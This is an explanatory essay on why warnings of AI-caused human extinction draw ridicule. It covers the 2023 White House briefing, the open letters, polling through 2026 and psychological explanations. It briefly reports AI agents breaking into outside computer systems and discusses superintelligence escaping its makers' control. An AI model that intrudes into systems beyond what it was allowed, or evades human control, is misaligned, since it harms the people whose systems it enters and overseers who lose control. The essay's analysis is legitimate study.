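# Is public ridicule of AI extinction warnings unavoidable, and how can a communication strategy be tested?

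## How were the first public warnings of AI extinction received, and what is in dispute?

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. People who warn of it are mostly concerned about a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. They fear it would have goals its makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to stop. A small group of researchers had been making this argument for about twenty years when it came up in the White House press room on 30 March 2023, and people laughed. Since then, those who believe the warning have argued about why some audiences laugh at it or dismiss it and whether they could communicate it better.

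The exchange came near the end of the daily briefing. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter had just asked whether President Biden would go to a baseball game, calling it "not a life-or-death question". Jean-Pierre laughed, agreed, and called on Peter Doocy of Fox News. Doocy first asked about an open letter in which, as he put it, a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI. The transcript records no laughter at that question. Jean-Pierre answered by pointing to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October.

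Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". Doocy replied, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She said that a comprehensive process was in place, a phrase she used five times in the whole exchange, and later that the administration was "taking this very seriously". The transcript records laughter from the room three more times, once just after Doocy repeated the words about everyone dying. Jean-Pierre then said "Thank you for the drama" and moved on.

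### The warnings themselves

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published the day before, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, whose institute, Mila, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" but did not predict that everyone would die. Its request was also narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the signatories were not asking for a ban on all AI research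 or on products already on the market.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the expert whom Doocy quoted without naming, thought a six-month pause was far too little. In a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called it better than nothing but declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger. He expected that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Making such a system safe might take thirty years, he argued, and people could not learn from a first failure if it killed everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike"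 if a country outside the agreement went ahead. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI safety write, copied out his reasoning and demands in a thread with the same title as the article.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. The statement gave no probability, described no mechanism and proposed no particular law, which is a large part of why so many people who disagreed on other issues could sign it.

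Yudkowsky gave the warning in stark terms again in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and they call for an international agreement to stop anyone from trying to build one. Even people who accept much of the argument have disagreed about the title.

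### Why the laughter has no single reading

Written records of the briefing disagree about what the audience laughed at, so the laughter may not show that they found the claim that AI would kill everyone funny. In the official transcript, the first laugh follows Doocy's question "Would you agree that does not sound good?", which is a joke by understatement. *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, on the news site Mediaite, records laughter in two places, the earlier one straight after the quotation. If Mediaite has the order right, some people laughed at the claim before Doocy had made any joke, but Mediaite attributes the laughs to his dramatic questioning. In the Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks…* (Asher, 2023) reports only that the press secretary and several others chuckled. Both outlets put the Thursday briefing on a Friday, so the official transcript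 is probably more reliable, though it doesn't show why people laughed.

Doocy had also changed the claim, as Fox News showed by printing the exchange beside the sentence from Time. Yudkowsky had written that everyone dying was the most likely result of building superhuman AI under particular conditions. In Doocy's version, everyone would die unless AI development stopped indefinitely, with no mention of superhuman AI and no explanation of why. Doocy was known for sparring with the administration's spokespeople, and he raised the subject moments after a question about baseball. Some listeners may also have found the demand for an indefinite pause more far-fetched than the danger. The exchange did not mention the airstrikes, which were the subject of much of the angry argument online that week.

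A better comparison is an exchange in the same room two months later, on 31 May, when a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, about the CAIS statement. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for that day records Kirby saying that there was both promise and peril, and that "yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." The transcript marks laughter elsewhere in the briefing but not in this exchange, so probably nobody laughed.

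| | 30 March, first question | 30 March, second question | 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is warning | A thousand signatories | One unnamed expert | Experts who signed a joint statement |
| The danger as the reporter put it | "Profound risks to society and humanity" | "Literally everyone on Earth will die" | AI could lead to human extinction |
| What the reporter asked | Will you regulate it? | Would you agree that does not sound good? | Does the National Security Council take this seriously? |
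| Who answered | Jean-Pierre | Jean-Pierre | Kirby |
| Laughter in the transcript | None | Yes | None |

The May exchange shows that Washington reporters don't always laugh at a mention of human extinction by AI, but it does little to explain why they laughed in March. Between the second column and the third, the number of people warning went up, "will" became "could", the demand for a pause dropped out, the reporter asked a straight question, and a different official answered. By then the White House had also held a meeting with the heads of AI companies, which Kirby mentioned in his answer. Any one of these changes, or several together, might have prevented laughter in May, and two transcripts are not enough to tell which.

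Not everyone who supported the warning saw March as a defeat. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread likened the clip to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film satire in which officials and television hosts shrug off a comet about to hit the Earth. But another advocate, writing elsewhere within days, described the sudden public attention as the best thing that had happened to AI safety so far. That writer found it most remarkable that a Fox News reporter had raised the subject at the White House and received a serious, if vague, reply, and thought the president had very likely now heard of the field. A third advocate would have left the most quotable lines out of the Time article, but granted that its bluntness may have got it into the briefing.

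### Ridicule and its neighbours

The confusion arises partly because people say "they laughed at us" about several different reactions. Ridicule means treating a claim as too laughable to need an answer. The newsletter Pessimists Archive, which collects old panics about new technology, came close to pure ridicule that week. Its *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose predictions of mass famine failed, and calls both clueless.

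Some commentators took Yudkowsky's warning seriously without fully agreeing with him. *Open the AI Doors* (RealClearBooks, 2023), by a writer who covers AI and is optimistic about it, rejects his view. The writer feared that dire warnings would halt a valuable technology, but watched the briefing and "saw nothing to chuckle at". For advocates, this is a good kind of opponent to have, because someone who worries that a warning may succeed has stopped treating it as a joke. *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (as printed in BusinessWorld, 2023), by the historian Niall Ferguson, is closer to the warning but does not adopt Yudkowsky's programme. It groups AI with nuclear weapons and biological warfare and describes Yudkowsky as "not some random Cassandra".

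Indifference is harder to see because it leaves nothing to quote. An indifferent person hears the claim, and may even accept it, but gives it no further thought. Avoidance can look the same, but the person has noticed the claim and steers away from it. When Fox News asked the White House afterwards whether it was worried about AI, Jean-Pierre referred the question to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later. That may have been avoidance, or the press office may just have been busy. It is equally unclear whether her five mentions of a comprehensive process were avoidance. Some people may laugh to get past an uncomfortable moment, so a person could laugh at the warning and also be frightened by it.

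The remaining terms describe possible causes of a reaction. Framing is the wording, tone, comparisons, stated certainty and requested action used to present a claim. The subject effect is the part of a reaction that is due to what is claimed, and it remains when the framing is held fixed. The messenger effect is the part that is due to who speaks. Suppose Doocy had quoted an astronomer on an approaching asteroid, in the same deadpan tone, and had asked whether that didn't sound good. If the room had laughed just as hard, the March laughter would have had little to do with AI and much to do with Doocy's joke. If the room had fallen silent, the subject would seem to be the cause. To test for a messenger effect, one would keep the AI sentence and the joke but have someone else deliver them, such as a physicist or a general.

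Stated certainty is harder to place in this scheme than the rest. A press adviser would see "could" in place of "will" as a gentler way to give the same warning. Yudkowsky would disagree. He wrote in Time that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance", so a version that said only that would have dropped part of his claim. Advice to soften the framing can become advice to change the claim, and this debate is heated partly because people disagree about when that happens.

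### Three disputes in one

The argument over the briefing, and over most of the warnings since, runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One dispute is about what causes the ridicule. Some advocates think the idea itself does, because it sounds like the plot of a film no matter who says it. Others blame the wording, the delivery or the speaker. These explanations can all be partly true, in which case the dispute is about how much each one contributes.

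The cause of the ridicule does not settle whether a message can avoid it, though people often argue as if it did. Even if the subject itself provokes much of the laughter, a sober setting or a long list of eminent signatories might outweigh that effect, as perhaps happened on 31 May. Ridicule caused entirely by framing may still be hard to prevent, because advocates do not control how reporters quote them, just as Yudkowsky had no say in how Doocy quoted his sentence from Time.

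Another open question is whether the ridicule matters if the same message persuades other people. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, one commenter expected the field to lose its credibility because of the Time article, especially among people who sympathised with safety work but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another commenter replied that friends and relatives with no connection to the field had grown noticeably more worried in recent months, and suggested showing the article to a few such people. Polls have since found that this worry is widespread. The two commenters had different audiences in mind, so both could have been right. Which strategy was better depends on whose opinion changes what governments do.

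Somebody tried the experiment on four friends who neither worked on AI nor belonged to the movement. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts who thought it possible and favoured slowing down drastically. Another agreed that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous and wanted safeguards, but found the article overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. Neither treated the claim as a joke, but they were thoughtful people answering a friend in private, a very different audience from a room full of reporters.

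## Does most of the public find the idea laughable?

Judging by polls, most of the public probably does not find the idea laughable. In September 2026, about three in four Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and only about one in five told another that the risk of AI destroying humanity was very small or zero. But people who are worried can still laugh at the idea, and the results vary a great deal with the question asked.

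### The polls of 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found the highest recent level of concern among Americans. In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll followed a summer of news about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) breaking into outside computer systems.

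A threat to human survival could come from people using AI as well as from AI itself. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So some of the 73% may have been thinking of a terrorist or hostile government using AI, rather than the superintelligence with its own goals that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

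The polling firm Public First instead asked about the size of the risk, in an online survey of 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The "almost certain" answer is hard to interpret, because a person can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting that it will.

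That same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is closer to the fear of AI with its own goals, but harming people is much less extreme than killing everyone.

Far fewer people expect extinction than worry about it. The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before most of the summer's news. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

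Britons are about as worried as Americans. In December 2025, the polling company YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned.

### Has the worry grown?

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked people in the United States how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first wave, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. Some readers suspected that the earlier questions had pushed people towards worry, because one had quoted the open letter's phrase about profound risks to humanity.

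YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens later that month. This time it listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, and then asked the rest how concerned they were. It asked about a pause only after these questions. The result was again 46%.

The worry then faded and came back. The share was 43% in November 2023, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you…* (2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults from 27 November to 3 December 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. YouGov (2026) found 45% in a poll of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026. The smaller polls have a margin of error of three or four points, so the dip is probably real, but the spring 2026 figure is indistinguishable from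 the one three years earlier. Over those three years, AI improved enormously and the warnings multiplied.

The total has probably risen since then, because liberals have become much more concerned. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports shares of 61% and 44% in the newest wave. Now that the two groups differ, conservatives could come to mock the warning because liberals believe it.

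That has not clearly happened yet. In Politico's poll, 60% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". The gap is wider on AI risks in general. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious in September.

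YouGov's British surveys go back further and use a different question, in which people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, and 7% in February 2022. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase…* (2023) reports that the share was 17% by June 2023, just after the CAIS statement. The American figure was similar in August 2025, when 16% chose AI (YouGov, 2025).

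YouGov's British surveys also asked whether the government should be drawing up realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. The share who said yes rose from 27% in 2016 to 64% in 2023, about the same as for meteorites or for volcanoes and tsunamis. People do not usually want officials to plan for something they regard as a joke, so the idea probably became much less laughable to Britons over those seven years.

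### What people name without a prompt

Nearly all these figures come from questions that mentioned AI ending humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, has collected unprompted answers since December 2022. It asks people to list, in order of probability, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware of the risk if they name AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they name only "technology".

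| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

For each survey, the group recruited about 300 adults in the United States who were fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The margin of error on the 34% figure would be about five points in a random sample of that size. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the jumps to 24% and then 34% are probably too large to be chance. Awareness grew by about 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys, the same rate as in the months after ChatGPT's launch.

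Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) uses a method that its author calls rough. Some participants did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves, and the author does not think the 34% means much by itself. The author is more confident that awareness has risen since the start of the year, and suspects that faster AI progress and news coverage of the summer's incidents are the reasons.

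People who do paid studies online probably hear more about AI than most Americans do, which is another reason not to apply the 34% to the whole country. In December 2025, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI from memory. Four months earlier, only 16% of YouGov's more representative sample had picked it from a list, which should be easier. Worry may also have risen in between, and YouGov's list offered ten other causes, some of which people might not have thought of themselves. The trend is more trustworthy than the level, provided that Prolific has kept attracting similar people.

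According to the Existential Risk Observatory, some readers of its previous update objected that a top-three list shows little about how seriously people take each item. Someone who has heard the case about AI may still rank three other dangers above it, and someone who lists AI third may think all three are wildly improbable. The author accepted both points but doubted they mattered much, reasoning that few people have three other serious extinction worries and most regard human extinction as "extremely unlikely, almost absurd".

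If that is right, some of the laughter at AI warnings is a reaction to the idea of extinction, and people would also laugh at warnings about other causes. The Observatory has also tried asking people for the probability of extinction. Many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they did not see AI as an existential risk.

### Why the answers range from 75% to 6%

| What people had to do | Where and when | Source | Share |
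|---|---|---|---|
| Say they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | Britain, December 2025 | YouGov | 75% |
| Say they were concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 73% |
| Rate the risk that AI could destroy humanity as moderate or higher | US, September 2026 | The Express Tribune | 63% |
| Say they were concerned that AI will end the human race | US, spring 2026 | YouGov | 45% |
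| Name AI unprompted among three possible causes of extinction | US, August 2026 | Existential Risk Observatory | 34% |
| Call extinction because of AI likely | US, early summer 2026 | Jain | 27% |
| Pick AI from a list as one of up to three likeliest causes | US, August 2025 | YouGov | 16% |
| Put AI among their top two issues | US, early summer 2026 | Jain | 6% |

The wording explains part of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45%. It is easier to be concerned that something could threaten human survival than that it will end the human race. The summer's news may also have raised Quinnipiac's figure, but it need not be the main reason. The British poll used similarly mild wording and found three-quarters of people already concerned nine months earlier. YouGov also let Americans answer "not sure", and 18% did. Leaving them out raises its figure only to 54%, so that option accounts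 for less than half of the gap.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Parents can be very concerned about a child drowning at a pool party without thinking it at all likely. Similarly, some people who say AI extinction concerns them mean that they expect it, and others mean that it would be terrible. So 45% can be concerned in one poll while only 27% call extinction likely in another.

Naming a particular danger makes people more worried as well. In its second poll of April 2023, before mentioning any cause, YouGov found that 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Yet 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, and 46% about AI. This is illogical, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race must also fear that it will end. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more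 probable than the general outcome it belongs to. The same thing may have happened in early 2026, when YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Slightly more were concerned about AI a month later, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

Alien invasion is a useful benchmark because many people would find the idea funny. In April 2023, 25% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end the human race. In August 2025, when people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 2% chose aliens. So the concern people report when asked about a specific threat can be very weak.

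The corresponding figures for AI are 46% in 2023 and 16% in 2025, and for nuclear weapons or nuclear war they are 66% and 55%. The two questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people take AI much more seriously than aliens and much less seriously than nuclear war. Fewer people worried about asteroids than AI in 2023 (37%), but more people chose asteroids than AI in 2025 (22%).

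Limiting respondents to three choices can also mislead. Only 12% of Democrats chose AI in August 2025, compared with 18% of Republicans, probably in part because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change.

The likelihoods people state can also reflect shallow beliefs. In April 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next ten years. If they believed this the way people believe they will retire, it would presumably show in how they saved and planned.

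Salience, or how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, is at the bottom of the table. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did put AI there. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether people treat AI as a pressing issue.

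Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, which was an unpopular idea even before it happened, though polls at that point gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, feared that it might take a crisis to make AI salient.

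Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. Some people may think extinction is centuries away, some may think nothing can stop it, and some may never have thought about the question before answering. Prices, jobs and health care also compete for only two places on the list. Low salience mostly reflects indifference or helplessness, which is a different problem for advocates than ridicule.

### Do worried people laugh?

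The people most likely to find the warning laughable are those who rule it out. In April 2023, 10% of Americans told YouGov that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. In spring 2026, 16% were not at all concerned, and that September 22% of Politico's respondents saw a very small risk or none. The questions differed, but the results suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of Americans dismiss the idea more or less completely. Not all of them would laugh, because some will have considered the argument and found a flaw in it.

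Others dismiss the warning without thinking it absurd. Politico's pollsters asked Americans why AI company leaders say their technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders sincerely believed it, while 26% thought it was marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important. People in the second group may not find the warning funny, and a more sober tone would not necessarily change their minds.

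Some of the public's worry about AI is clearly too shallow to be evidence about ridicule. In April 2023, 10% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats YouGov listed, including aliens, so part of the concern about AI comes from people who worry about everything or tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. Most people also don't think of extinction first. In the 2023 British survey, 17% said their first thoughts about AI had to do with an apocalypse, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

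Concern about AI ending humanity is higher among people who use AI or say they know a great deal about it, whereas a mere reflex would probably be strongest among those who know least. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the share was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. Age may explain part of this, because young people use AI more and were twice as likely as the over-65s to be concerned (60% to 30%).

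Fear that AI will cause extinction is also distinct from a general dislike of AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in 2023, 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of adults under 30. Yet younger people were more worried that AI would end the human race. Pew's overall figure has hardly changed, at 52% in both 2023 and 2026, while the share of the Observatory's participants who named AI unprompted nearly tripled.

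So most Americans probably don't regard the idea as a joke when they think about it alone, but they may react differently in company. A survey is close to a private conversation, since nobody smirks at the answer and the question is asked in the same neutral tone as one about taxes. Quinnipiac's release mentions an answer that people volunteered, so its respondents probably spoke to an interviewer, and nearly three-quarters still admitted concern. But a stranger recording answers is much less intimidating than a group of colleagues.

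A few people can also start a whole room laughing. In April 2023, 10% of Americans thought it impossible for AI to end the human race. Fifty Americans picked at random would have included five such people on average, and the chance of including at least one would have been 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If one or two of them laughed, people with no firm opinion might laugh along, and the worried ones might keep quiet or join in. White House reporters are not a random sample of Americans, and people who think something impossible do not always laugh at it, but a room could laugh at the idea even when most of the public is worried about it.

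Pluralistic ignorance would make this worse. It occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view, wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one, and behave accordingly. The usual example is a lecture that nobody has understood. When the lecturer asks for questions, each student sees no raised hands, assumes the others understood, and stays silent, which reinforces everyone else's mistake. Similarly, someone worried about AI could take a room's laughter as evidence that everyone else finds the idea laughable, and join in.

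The polls above record people's own views, so they cannot show whether this happens with AI. To find out, a pollster could ask people whether they are concerned about AI ending humanity and what share of others they think are concerned. If 73% were concerned but the average guess was 40%, people would be underestimating others' concern by 33 points. The pollster could then tell half of the respondents the true figure and see whether that half became more willing to raise the subject with friends or at work. If they did, publishing the polls might reduce ridicule. If people already guessed correctly, or if the true figure made no difference, advocates would have to look for another reason why worried people stay silent.

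The guess would have to be about the people whose reactions matter to the person guessing. A reporter may know that most Americans are worried about AI and still expect their own colleagues to laugh at a warning about extinction.

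## Why might the subject draw ridicule however it is put?

Those who blame the subject itself for the ridicule think a reporter who expects laughter is right. Even a soberly worded warning tells people that machines may soon kill everyone, and many will find that absurd before they hear any argument for it.

Extinction warnings draw ridicule partly because people already know the idea from films. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to press for AI regulation but doubt that warnings of extinction will persuade people to do so. They grant that *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* help people to picture losing control of AI. But the films also feature charismatic heroes and killer robots, so audiences may associate an AI takeover with superhero villains rather than with policy. Careful wording cannot remove the resemblance, because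 a speaker who avoids the word "robot" still has to describe a machine that outwits its makers and kills them, as in the films.

The claim also has no precedent. Someone who hears a flood warning can remember a flood, or pictures of one. Nobody has seen a superintelligence kill people, so the listener has only an argument to rely on. Trippenbach and colleagues say that for most people, accepting the danger feels like "a leap of faith".

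The warning also implies that respected institutions are failing badly. If it is true, some of the world's most admired companies are building something that would kill everyone, and governments are letting them. A listener who trusts those institutions can reasonably treat their lack of alarm as evidence against the warning. Suppose she gives the warning a 10% chance of being right before she considers what governments are doing, and thinks there is a 5% chance they would do so little if the danger were real and a 95% chance if it were not. Bayes' rule then lowers her estimate to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.6%. A better-worded warning might raise the 10%, but her trust in governments would still lower her final estimate sharply.

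This may matter most among people whom institutions serve well. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where some of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that men and better-off people were the most optimistic about AI. Other research has found that wealthier people trust institutions more, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect the two findings are connected. If they are right, senior officials and established journalists may be unusually hard to convince, though the survey did not look at either group separately.

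All this explains disbelief better than laughter. People disbelieve recession forecasts every year without laughing at them. The size of the claim might make the difference. If everyone on Earth is about to die, every other question at a press briefing is trivial and carrying on is bizarre. Listeners who cannot take that in may laugh because polite disagreement seems out of place. But reporters probably did not laugh when a colleague raised extinction in the same room in May 2023, so size alone is not enough.

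### Had gentler messages already failed?

Some supporters of blunt warnings also argue from experience. In an online discussion of the Time article, a critic suggested that Yudkowsky might be writing for people as they ought to be rather than as they are. A defender replied that Yudkowsky believed he had tried the critic's more accommodating approach for a long time without success. The defender added that Yudkowsky had watched many others try other things and fail, and was now trying something different.

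If years of gentle wording met with the same dismissal, wording is probably not the main cause of it. But this account is second-hand and omits which messages Yudkowsky tried, who heard them, and how those people reacted. The critic answered that it is hard to judge what works, because attitudes may have shifted more in the previous six months than in the whole of the 2010s. A message that failed in 2015 might have succeeded after ChatGPT.

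The two sides also meant different things by failure. Another participant thought the earlier approach had worked because it had built a community of researchers making progress on controlling AI. The defender replied that this progress was much too slow and might take 200 years to solve the problem, when superintelligence was 14 years away. An approach can be too slow in this way without drawing ridicule.

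Yudkowsky's own account in Time suggests that the subject itself does not cause the ridicule. He described twenty years of trying to get people in the AI industry to take the danger seriously. Their careers were at stake, which gave them a reason to dismiss the warning however plausible it sounded. He also wrote that, according to friends, people outside the industry who heard about the risk for the first time tended to respond, "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.) This is also hearsay, but it suggests that these newcomers took the warning seriously.

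Milder messages have had mixed results since then. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the one-sentence CAIS statement the most successful effort so far to capture public and media attention. Yet they found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low afterward, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Low search traffic is a sign of indifference or avoidance, since people who found the idea funny would presumably have searched for it occasionally.

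### What does psychology predict?

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the muted response to AI extinction warnings on three features of human psychology, and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the warnings. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, and none of the three features would mainly lead people to laugh.

**Avoiding reminders of death.** According to terror management theory, people would find the knowledge of their own death unbearable without two defences: a shared worldview that gives life lasting meaning, and the self-esteem that comes from living up to it. Trippenbach and colleagues think that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers people's defences, so they notice it and then dismiss it. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains that the theory predicts people will avoid conscious thoughts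 of death by suppressing them, for instance by turning off the news, or by denying that they are vulnerable. Laughing could be another way to push the thought aside, but the theory gives no reason to think it is more likely than turning off the news.

According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953 three reactions to frightening subjects: not paying attention, turning on the communicator, and forgetting or playing down the threat. Mocking someone who warns of disaster would be an example of turning on the communicator.

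Most terror management experiments test a less direct effect of thinking about death. Typically, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a delay, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

Such results have often failed to replicate. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated an experiment in which thinking about death had made people like an essay that set humans apart from animals more. They found no sign of the effect in 128 volunteers. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report a set of failed replications. In the Many Labs 4 project, more than a dozen laboratories reran another classic experiment and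 could not reproduce its result, whether or not the original researchers had advised them.

*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 estimates of whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Published results can exaggerate an effect, because journals prefer positive findings and researchers can choose the analysis that gives the most favorable result. When the team corrected for this, its estimates of the average effect ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, and several were indistinguishable from zero.

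These failures cast doubt on the claim that thinking about death makes people cling to their worldview, but not on the simpler observation that people dislike talking about death, even with those they love. People can still act on a message they dislike, though. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes mixed results from research on frightening health messages. It also cites an analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, which found that messages about preventing infectious disease worked better when they stressed the benefits of acting rather than the disadvantages of not acting. If the same is true of AI warnings, their framing affects how people react.

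**People underestimate exponential growth**, expecting something that doubles at regular intervals to grow far more slowly than it does. If an AI ability doubles every six months, after one year it is 4 times its starting level, a gain of 3. Someone who expects the same gain every year will predict 16 times the starting level after five years, but ten doublings make it 1,024 times. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975, including evidence that highly educated people make this mistake even when they know about it. They argue that the mistake makes forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically within a few years, feel unrealistic.

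The bias is well established, but the experiments tested how people judge growth in general, not how they react to AI warnings. The bias would mostly make people indifferent, because a danger that seems a century away can wait, though it might also lead some to laugh at anyone who gives an early date. It affects when people expect superintelligence, but has little bearing on whether they think superintelligence would kill everyone. Some people also reject the forecasts because they doubt that AI will keep accelerating, not because they miscalculate growth.

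Trippenbach and colleagues claim that people struggle to engage with dangers they cannot relate to their own experience. This goes beyond the self-reference effect it is based on, which is that people remember a word better if they have considered whether it describes them. The effect on memory is well supported, but it is weak evidence about how people respond to political messages. The broader claim predicts that people would be indifferent to the warning and forget it, rather than ridicule it. "Everyone dies" also plainly includes the listener, even though the listener has no experience to compare it with.

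The availability heuristic fits that problem better. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can think of an example of extinction by AI. Trippenbach and colleagues use the heuristic only to explain why news about present harms moves people, but it may also explain some of the ridicule, because people once laughed at asteroid warnings for the same reason.

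### How asteroids stopped being funny

In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth asteroids and comets, recalls how people reacted in the early 1990s to the idea that one might hit the Earth. They would laugh and say, "Yeah, when was the last time?" Astronomers called this the giggle factor.

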